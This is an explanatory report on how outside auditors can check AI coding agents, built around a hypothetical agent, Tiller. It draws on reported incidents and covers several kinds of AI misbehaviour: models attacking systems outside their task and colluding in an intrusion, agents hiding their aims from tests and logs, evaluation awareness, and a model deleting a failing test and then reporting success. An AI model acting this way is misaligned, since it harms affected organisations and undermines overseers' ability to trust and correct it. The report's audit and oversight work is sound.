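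The same log can also support more than one account of an incident. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because the models had mostly written that they believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, though the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single results without the preceding context, were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, so an auditor who had copied the model's stated reason into the register would have recorded the wrong cause.

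### Complaints and outside reports

The auditor then compares Larkfield's register with reports of what people outside the company noticed, including support tickets, public bug reports and any incident reports required by law. A complaint with no matching entry is a strong lead, and it may reveal a harm that the logs can't show, such as a customer losing two days of work after Tiller made a permitted change.

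A low number of complaints is weak evidence that little went wrong, because those affected may not notice. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed that anyone had entered their systems, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months. Once staff began to look, they found all three incidents by the following day.

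### Studying customers' sessions without reading them

Customers' sessions contain private code, and sometimes passwords or personal data, so the auditor may have no right to read them. The auditor can still study public use through privacy-preserving analysis. A model on Larkfield's servers writes a short description of each session without names or other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, counts the sessions in each group, and discards any group with fewer than, say, 25 different customers. The auditor sees only a label and a session count for each remaining group, such as "edits to database settings, 4,100 sessions".

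A series of small reports that each look reasonable can still identify someone. If a group has 26 customers in one report and 25 in a second that leaves out a single company, the reader knows that the company belongs to the group. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each count. Noise of about 10 hardly affects a count of 4,100 but makes a count of three meaningless.

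The method therefore works well for common behaviour but poorly for rare events. It can show that customers have begun using Tiller for a kind of work the auditor never tested, but it would hide a fault that wiped three customers' databases, because the group would fall below the minimum size. Larkfield also runs the software, so the auditor should insert invented sessions of known kinds, from enough invented customers to meet that minimum, and check that the software describes and counts them correctly.

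For rare faults, the auditor can ask customers for permission to read their sessions. Those who agree may be unusually careful or have nothing sensitive in their code, so their sessions can't be taken as typical. Larkfield could also run the auditor's detection program on all sessions and return only the number of alarms and the rule that triggered each one. The auditor would then ask the affected customers for access to only the sessions that raised alarms.

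### Simulated accounts

An auditor can also test the live product by posing as a customer, which researchers call a sock-puppet audit. Larkfield's auditor opens 20 accounts with different plans, settings and histories, fills them with invented projects, and sends tasks over several weeks. It keeps its own copy of every file and compares the copies afterwards. This evidence doesn't pass through Larkfield's logs, so the auditor can use it to check them.

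Paired accounts can show what changes Tiller's behaviour. Two accounts might be identical except that the user of one has given blanket approval for changes and the user of the other approves each change separately. If, across many tasks, Tiller deletes protected files only in the first account, the approval setting is the likely cause.

This design can't show that the failure rate is very low. If 20 accounts send 50 tasks each and the auditor finds no failures, the result rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, even if the 1,000 tasks are independent and typical of real use. Larkfield might also recognise the accounts, so the auditor should vary how it pays and connects, and the people who run the product should not know which accounts are the auditor's. The auditor can't use simulated customers to test claim (c), because that claim concerns internal use.

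Such tests can harm outsiders. AISI gave its agents internet access to download tools, and some of the agents contacted real people. It is now building finer controls on network access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test. An auditor using simulated accounts needs similar limits, because Tiller may treat an invented project as real and message a stranger who shares a name with someone in it.

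### Investigations after an incident

An outside investigator of a serious incident starts from the event and works backwards. Transluce, for example, publishes incident investigations and plans to keep investing in them alongside its work inside OpenAI. The most detailed public investigation with access to a company's records is by Wijk and colleagues. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read transcripts with raw chains of thought, traced messages between agents, and questioned nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

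Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the quality of the company's response. They could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but not why the alert of 27 June failed to stop them. The main public source on the alert's failure is OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not check.

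Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had set such a narrow scope and allowed only six days, why it gave the investigators no access to the model mainly responsible, and why it had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. Some of these questions have partial answers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. It told the team it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues attribute the missing logs partly to resets of the machines the agents ran on. None of this explains the narrow scope, which was the more serious restriction.

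METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its own incident.

An incident investigation cannot estimate how often similar incidents happen, because it begins with a case that somebody noticed. But other auditors can use its findings to decide what to search for. For example, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI is now searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

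### Drift

An opinion on Tiller as it ran in July may be wrong by December. By then Larkfield might have replaced the weights, rewritten the system prompt and connected the agent to a new service. Customers who once sent small bug reports might have started asking for changes to whole databases. Auditors call such changes drift. Drift most directly affects an opinion about a single date, but an audit of a period, like the one for claim (c), also does not cover the months that follow.

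Changing the prompt alone can greatly affect a model's conduct. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran models with the harness and system prompt that customers of its coding product receive. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level under the simpler prompts used for research. If Larkfield simplified Tiller's prompt to save computing costs, it might cause a similarly large change in the opposite direction.

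Drift can also make an old audit opinion too harsh. When Anthropic recreated part of the July incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave differently in real systems.

Auditors who only count incidents can miss a change in their severity. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, had risen sharply.

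Rules sometimes go unchanged as models become more capable. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, less capable models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. An auditor checking in July would have found that AISI was following its procedure, even though the procedure still relied on that earlier judgement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Larkfield and its auditor could agree on triggers like these:

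| Trigger | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Tests for claim (a), the search for planted and conflicting objectives, and a new sample of sessions |
| A new system prompt, harness or set of permissions | The main test for claim (a) and a sample of sessions from after the change |
| A new use, such as work with live credentials | The list of deployments and a targeted sample of the new sessions |
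| A serious incident at Larkfield, or at another company with a similar agent | A search of past logs for the same pattern, then interviews about any missed alerts |
| An unexplained rise in alerts, complaints or restored backups | An investigation of the cause, then any tests that it affects |
| Six months without another trigger | The list of deployments, interviews and a fresh random sample |

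Developers update their products often, and repeating the full audit after each small edit would be too expensive. The auditor can first rerun a short, fixed set of tests and review a few hundred new sessions. If it finds no change, it extends its earlier opinion to the new version and states what it checked. Larkfield must not decide alone which edits are small, so its servers should notify the auditor automatically whenever the weights, prompt or permissions change.

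## Checking versions, records and controls with methods from software auditing

Larkfield's servers can report every change to Tiller only if Larkfield and the auditor agree on what makes one version different from another. The auditor also has to know that customers are using the version it tested. Customers may have a different one because Larkfield shipped an update during the audit or because it cheated. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a form of cheating called "fairwashing", in which a provider gives users a biased model and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit.

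### Hashes, signatures and build records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If Larkfield alters even one number in Tiller's weights, the hash changes. The auditor can hash the weights before testing them, and later check that the file on the servers that answer customers has the same hash. The auditor should run the calculation itself, because software that Larkfield controls could print any string.

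Matching the weights' hash once doesn't show that the server will read the same weights later. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing company, uses a hash tree to check the weights each time the server reads them. Software splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes the results together until a single root hash remains. The server then checks each block against the tree when reading it. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013.

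Larkfield can also sign each release with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the release came from the key's holder and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record lists what went into the release, such as the version of the source code and the machine that compiled it. For ordinary software, an auditor can check this record by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing its hash with that of the release.

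That test is impractical for Tiller's weights. The auditor would have to repeat the training run, and tiny rounding differences between chips would probably produce a different file. The auditor can instead check a chain of hashes that Larkfield recorded during training, covering the starting checkpoint, data, grading software and final checkpoint of each stage. If the final checkpoint of one stage doesn't match the starting checkpoint of the next, Larkfield has left something out of its list of stages.

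A company could invent such a chain afterwards, so the records have to be locked while training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that records a tamper-evident fingerprint of intermediate results during fine-tuning. Trusted hardware then repeats randomly chosen blocks of the work. The system adds 11–36% to training and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, stores 179–304 GB for every 2,048 training samples.

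### Changes around fixed weights

Suppose Larkfield leaves the weights unchanged for six months. In June it shortens the system prompt, in July it gives Tiller a tool that can restart customers' servers, and in August a router starts sending short bug reports to a smaller, cheaper model. The hash of the weights still matches, but the auditor's opinion now describes a system that few customers use. Kind, in a personal blog, lists four things a customer might want to confirm: that the provider passed on the right input, used the right settings, ran the right model, and returned its output unaltered. A hash of the weights helps confirm only that the provider ran the right model.

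The auditor therefore needs a manifest, a list of everything that defines the system. For Tiller, it contains hashes of the weights, system prompt, tool definitions, filter rules, routing rules and harness code, and settings such as numerical precision. The servers hash the manifest and record the result with every task in the log, so the auditor can count how many tasks ran on the version it examined. The web pages Tiller reads and the outside services it calls can change while the manifest stays the same, so the log has to record them as they were when each task ran.

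Signing the log entries prevents later tampering but doesn't make them true. vrypan (2026) points out in *verifiable ai inference* that a signed record of the model, input and output proves only that the signer vouches for it.

Change control is the set of rules for who may alter the system and what they must do first. Its main record is the change log, which lists the reason for each change, the tests Larkfield ran and the person who approved the change. As with the incident register, the auditor should start from the server logs and look for a change-log entry matching each manifest. If the servers ran 46 manifests in the six months and the change log has entries for only 43, the auditor has three unexplained versions to investigate.

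### Proving which model answered

Outsiders without access to a provider's servers can compare the service's output with that of the model it claims to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Such a comparison can't distinguish a different model from a compressed copy of the right one. A match isn't conclusive either, because output-only checks often have limited robustness under realistic substitution, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

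Cryptographic proofs give much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to its weights and then prove that they produced a particular reply. The proof is "zero-knowledge", so the person who checks it learns nothing else about the weights.

Xia and colleagues explain how proofs for neural networks generally work. The prover rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations over whole numbers in a fixed range and commits to the weights and intermediate values. Most of the arithmetic consists of long sums. To check a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier sends the prover n random challenges, one per round, and each round halves the number of terms left. A sum of about a million terms therefore takes 20 rounds, and a prover who cheats will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one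 of them. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair is in an agreed table.

Proving which model produced an answer takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second, which takes about 72 times the chip time of normal use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve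 can prove which AI model really answered you*.

In September, two months before the release, *Beyond Training* (2026) had rated such proofs "Requires R&D" and found that none of four vendors offered them as a product. An overhead of 72 times is still too high to prove every customer's request, but it is low enough for an audit sample. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in 2.6 hours, and the auditor could check the proofs in under five hours. If all 1,000 were valid, the auditor could be 95% confident that Larkfield had used other weights for fewer than 0.3% of requests. Larkfield would have to commit to all its replies before the auditor chose the sample. Otherwise, it could run the right model only for the chosen requests.

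A valid proof has limits that matter to an auditor:

- It identifies weights without showing that they are any good. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size and structure but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller model. The auditor of Tiller can rule this out by computing the commitment from the weights it tested.
- It covers only the calculation the prover encoded. It would not reveal that Larkfield had switched off the command filter, and a customer who doesn't know the system prompt can't tell whether Larkfield changed it.
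- The calculation proved may differ slightly from the one that ran. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert models to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, and how to keep the two calculations identical is an open question.
- The proof software may have faults. Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because its choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

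Methods that need less computation give weaker evidence. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to all its activations for a request. The client picks a random output value, checks that it follows from the values in the layer before, then picks one of those and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it is guaranteed to catch only substitutes that behave very differently from the intended model, and each check reveals something about the weights. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another party can use to tell whether somebody altered the model or the prompt.

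| Method | Cost to the provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72–94 times normal chip time | Covers the model's calculation, not the harness |
| Random checks of activations | Milliseconds per request | May miss a substitute that behaves similarly |
| Activation fingerprints | Low | Statistical evidence only |
| Trusted hardware | Low | Depends on the chip's maker and the enclave's software |
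| Comparing outputs | None | Easily misled, and needs the reference weights |

Larkfield's auditor has the weights and works on the company's premises, so fingerprints and manifests are enough for most of its checks. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that copy network traffic between machines, for checks that also cover the harness. Inspectors could later confirm that only approved models and harnesses had run by examining random samples of records that the operator had committed to in advance.

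### A control's design and its operation

A company can have good rules for changing its product and not follow them. SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months.

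Larkfield's release gate is a control that can be audited this way. No new version of Tiller may reach customers until it has passed a set of safety tests and the head of safety has signed it off. For a Type I opinion dated 1 October, the auditor reads the rule, checks that the tests address the right dangers, and confirms that the release software blocks any version without a signature. METR did comparable work when it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capabilities. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, METR based its recommendations on documents about the method, without access to the weights.

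For a Type II opinion, the auditor checks what happened to all 46 versions that ran between April and September. Suppose 43 went through the gate and engineers released the other three as emergency fixes without a signature. A Type I auditor examining the gate on 1 October would have found it in good order and missed these lapses. The lapse rate is 6.5%, but the content of the three changes matters more. If one of them widened Tiller's permissions, customers used a more dangerous system that nobody had approved.

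If all 43 versions passed the safety tests, the auditor still doesn't know whether the gate would stop a faulty one. To find out, the auditor can submit a copy of Tiller with a planted fault. The auditor should also look for versions that failed at first and passed later, and find out whether engineers fixed the fault or changed the test.

A company can have controls on paper but fail to carry them out, with disastrous results. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies and a risk register, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. A gate can also work perfectly but have a useless threshold. If Larkfield's rule allowed a version that deletes protected files in 1 of every 100 tasks, the gate could operate without a lapse while claim (a) was false. Auditors of Tiller therefore have to judge the threshold as well as compliance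 with it.

A service that tests both controls and the product is now available. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a package from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body, that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. The package includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it has an interest in the market's growth. At Larkfield's pace of 46 versions in six months, there would be about 23 versions between quarterly tests.

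### What the ISO/IEC standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier checks that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. The certifier doesn't have to run the company's models or measure how often they fail. Larkfield could hold the certificate even if Tiller deleted files every day, so the certificate is no evidence for claim (a). But a certified company should have certain records, including internal audit reports and records of corrective actions, and the auditor can ask for them.

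ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for management system certifiers, on matters such as auditors' competence and the time an audit needs. This should make certificates from different firms more comparable, but they still cover only the management system.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI systems is closer to what an auditor of Tiller needs, but it is unfinished. The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. National bodies voted on the draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC still listed it as unpublished in April 2026. The draft contains no single method for all AI systems and states that only "some" can be verified against a specification.

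The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines verification as checking that a system meets its specification, and validation as checking that it serves its intended use, in its outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). NIST considers formal verification of large models generally unachievable. It also expects trouble with methods that test a system's parts separately and then together, because a model's effect on the other parts is hard to predict.

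### Common Criteria and aviation software

The Common Criteria, an older international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, shows how much an auditor can do with a complete specification. It has seven evaluation assurance levels. At the lowest, EAL1, the evaluator tests the product's functions against its documentation. At EAL4, the evaluator also examines the design and some of the source code. At EAL7, the developer has to supply a mathematical description of the design and prove that it matches the security requirements. A higher level means a more rigorous examination of the developer's claims, however limited those claims may be.

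DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, bases the amount of checking on the harm a failure could cause. At level C, tests based on the written requirements must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

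Tiller's command filter, for example, should block a command that deletes a file if the file is protected or the customer's approval is missing.

| Test | Deletes a file | File is protected | Approval is missing | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Block |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Allow |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Allow |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Block |

Tests 1 and 2 produce both possible decisions, which is enough for level B, but a filter that ignored missing approvals would pass both tests. Level A requires all four tests. Tests 3 and 4 differ only in whether approval is missing, so they show whether the filter checks for it. The four tests cover only half of the eight possible combinations.

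In both schemes, the developer traces written requirements to the parts of the design that meet them. Under DO-178C, the developer also traces every piece of code back to a requirement, which reveals any code that no requirement calls for. Nobody can trace requirements this way in Tiller's model, because no particular group of weights implements the requirement to leave protected files alone.

Several of the schemes' practices remain useful without a full specification. A Common Criteria evaluation uses a document to fix the product's boundary and security claims before testing begins, and an AI auditor can use the manifest and the agreed claims in the same way. The auditor can also follow DO-178C in requiring more evidence where failure would do more harm. Tracing is still possible between each claim and the controls and tests that support it, in both directions. It can reveal claims that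 no test supports and controls that serve no claim, such as a filter rule that may be left over from an abandoned feature.

Some parts of the system have exact specifications, and auditors can apply software auditing methods to them in full. Larkfield could prove mathematically that the filter never passes a recognised deletion command without approval, whatever the model writes. This guarantee covers only commands that the filter recognises. Tiller could write a script that deletes files and then run it with a command that looks harmless, so the auditor should check whether the operating system enforces the same permissions.

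### Internal auditors and when to rely on them

An outside auditor visits for a few weeks or months, while Larkfield changes Tiller almost twice a week. An internal audit function could watch the product all year. It is a team inside the company that examines the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers responsible for them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that its work cover three levels:

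| Level | Examples | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability of refusals | Most direct evidence of danger | Expensive, and out of date soonest |
| System | Access rights, logs, monitoring, protection of weights | Shows how safeguards work in practice | Doesn't show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Release gates, overrides, board oversight | Cheap, and stays valid longest | Can look sound while technical controls fail |

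The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Insiders know the systems and can handle secret material, and outsiders add expertise and credibility. Staff who helped design a control should not audit it until after a cooling-off period. Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year, but the paper puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss most of them. The paper also suggests extra audits after serious incidents and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when a new risk appears.

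Financial auditors already have rules for using internal auditors' work. Under ISA 610, the international standard on the subject, an outside auditor considers whether the internal auditors are objective and competent, work systematically, and control the quality of their work. If they fall short on any of these, the outside auditor can't use their work. Otherwise, the outside auditor may use some of it, but must repeat part of it, do more of the work directly where judgement or risk is high, and take full responsibility for the audit opinion.

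Suppose Larkfield's internal auditors have checked all 46 versions of Tiller against the release gate's rules. The outside auditor repeats the check on 15 versions chosen at random. If the internal team got five of the 46 wrong, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The outside auditor should also recheck the three emergency releases, because it already knows something went wrong there.

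Internal auditors' work is most useful for routine checks with a clear answer, such as whether a signature came before a release. The outside auditor should not rely on it to decide whether the gate's threshold is strict enough, whether a reviewer was right to dismiss an alert, or whether a pattern in Tiller's activations amounts to an objective. Those questions require judgement, and an unwelcome answer could harm the internal auditors' employer.

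### Which software-audit methods carry over

| Method | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Carries over | Weights, prompts and rules are files like any others |
| Tests of a release gate over a period | Carries over | The gate has written rules, and each release leaves a record |
| Certification of a management system | Carries over | It concerns the company's procedures, whatever the product |
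| Provenance records | Carries over with changes | They must include data, graders and checkpoints, and rebuilding the weights is impractical |
| Change control | Carries over with changes | Prompts, tools, permissions and routing can matter as much as code |
| Reliance on internal auditors | Carries over with changes | It suits routine checks, but few people have both audit and AI expertise |
| Fault seeding | Carries over with changes | Planted faults in a model may be easier to find than natural ones |
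| Regression tests | Carries over with changes | Output varies, so each old failure needs many replays |
| Separate tests of each component | Carries over with changes | The harness's parts can be isolated, but the model's effect on them is hard to predict |
| Coverage of statements and conditions | Carries over for the harness only | A few inputs can exercise most of a model's arithmetic and reveal little about the next input |
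| Formal verification | Carries over for small exact parts only | The filter can have a complete specification, but the model can't |
| Tracing requirements to code | Does not carry over to the model | No identifiable group of weights implements a given requirement |
| Line-by-line code review | Does not carry over to the model | Nobody can read the weights as instructions |

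## Weighing the evidence and writing the opinion

Larkfield's auditor has finished its tests and must now reach a conclusion about each claim. Financial auditors express their conclusions in one of four standard forms.

### The four forms of opinion

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | What it could mean for claim (a), a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material error | The evidence supports the rate |
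| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence is material but affects only one part of the accounts | The evidence supports the rate, except that the auditor couldn't test tasks from customers who forbid Larkfield to reuse their data |
| Adverse | Material errors affect the accounts as a whole | Tiller fails more often than Larkfield claims |
| Disclaimer | The gaps in the evidence are too wide for any opinion | Tiller recognised every test, and Larkfield withheld the logs of real use |

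Readers sometimes take a disclaimer for a mild adverse opinion, but accounts that an auditor couldn't check may be perfectly correct.

The forms of audit opinion don't fully suit AI systems. A company's accounts are mostly figures, but an AI developer's risk report is mostly an argument, so an auditor may accept its conclusion while rejecting its reasoning. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do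 the research.

METR agreed with Anthropic's claim but found the company's argument for it inadequate. An AI auditor should therefore give separate opinions on a company's claim and on the argument for it.

### What a clean search is worth

Larkfield's auditor can't give an opinion on the broad form of claim (b), that Tiller has no conflicting objective, because no agreed criteria exist for judging it. But the auditor did search for a conflicting objective, and readers will want to know how much the result should reassure them.

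Suppose the searchers found six of the ten objectives that their colleagues had planted in copies of Tiller, raised no false alarms on the ten harmless copies, and found nothing in Tiller itself. Suppose also that before the search there was a 10% chance that Tiller had a conflicting objective. All these inputs are invented. Among 1,000 models like Tiller, 100 would have such an objective and the search would miss 40 of them. The other 900 would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a conflicting objective in 40 of 940 cases, or about 4%. In general, for a prior probability p, a catch rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the chance that remains after a clean result is

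p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With no false alarms, the answer moves with the two other inputs like this:

| Prior probability | Search catches 30% | Search catches 60% | Search catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9.1% |

The prior matters most and has the least evidence to support it. The catch rate is also uncertain. Six finds in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 30%, and natural objectives may be harder to find than planted ones. False alarms hardly matter here. If the search wrongly flagged one in ten models that had no such objective, the 4.3% estimate would rise to 4.7%.

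The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. The formula shows when this is a flaw. A clean result doesn't change the prior if the search can't detect conflicting objectives, but if the search catches 60% of them, a clean result cuts the odds of one by a factor of 2.5. The auditor should publish that factor and how it measured the catch rate, and let readers apply their own prior, because a bare "4%" would look like a measurement.

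### When one cause spoils several tests

The auditor also has behavioural tests and deployment logs. Suppose each of these would miss half of all conflicting objectives, while the search of the internals would miss 40%. If their misses are independent, all three would miss only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of such objectives. Three clean results would then reduce the probability that the system has a conflicting objective from the prior of 10% to about 1.1%.

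But all three could fail if Tiller hides its aims. It may then behave well in any task that looks like a test and leave its plans out of its chain of thought, where the people and models reading the logs would look for them. The search of the internals is less vulnerable to this, but researchers record activations while the model works on particular prompts. If none of those prompts brings the hidden objective into play, the activations may contain no trace of it.

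Suppose one in five models with a conflicting objective can hide it in this way, and the miss rates above apply only to the rest. The three methods together then miss 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 28% of conflicting objectives, and three clean results leave a 3% chance of one instead of 1.1%. Even if every method always caught the other four in five, that chance would fall only to 2.2%. Evidence that the finished model can't influence, such as records of what training rewarded, would help more.

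Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered, and supports this with four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and the training that the models actually received each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail for the same reason, but two of these could. If a model can hide misalignment from an alignment assessment, an earlier model may have done the same, and Anthropic's good experience with it would then be weak evidence. The limitations Anthropic lists for this section include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

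Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the explanation, both organisations' good results are weaker evidence, and their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

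Evidence can also raise the probability of a conflicting objective. Suppose the auditor finds two sessions in Larkfield's internal logs in which Tiller deleted a failing test and then reported success. If a model with a conflicting objective would leave such traces half the time, and a clumsy model without one a tenth of the time, the odds rise fivefold and the probability goes from the 4.3% left by the search to 18%. If the traces are only twice as likely under a conflicting objective, the probability rises to about 8%. These ratios are also invented, and a real auditor would struggle to defend any particular value. It is easier to defend the claim that the traces raise the probability, and that is reason enough to go back and examine those sessions before writing anything.

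### METR's judgements on Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR published three documents about Anthropic that together come closer to an audit opinion than anything else on a frontier developer. Two of them review sections of the August Risk Report, which covers models up to 15 July, and the third estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their misalignment review of 20 October as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own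 methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for agreeing affects how long the opinion stays valid. Good safeguards might still protect people from a more capable model, but an opinion based on limited capabilities weakens with every release. The admission about detection also limits how much assurance the opinion can give. An accountant who doubted that their procedures would reveal a material error could not offer reasonable assurance, and a best guess from documents is closer to limited assurance at most. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such reviews generally show how safeguards should work but reveal little about how they perform under stress.

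METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November. The reviewers had access to the private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording on a related point, where the two differed. In the published report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested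 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the margin of error is too wide to place 1.97 on either side of two, and readers could not have guessed from the public wording how close the estimate was.

METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, assessed whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, computing use, staffing data and staff surveys. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

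Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
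| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

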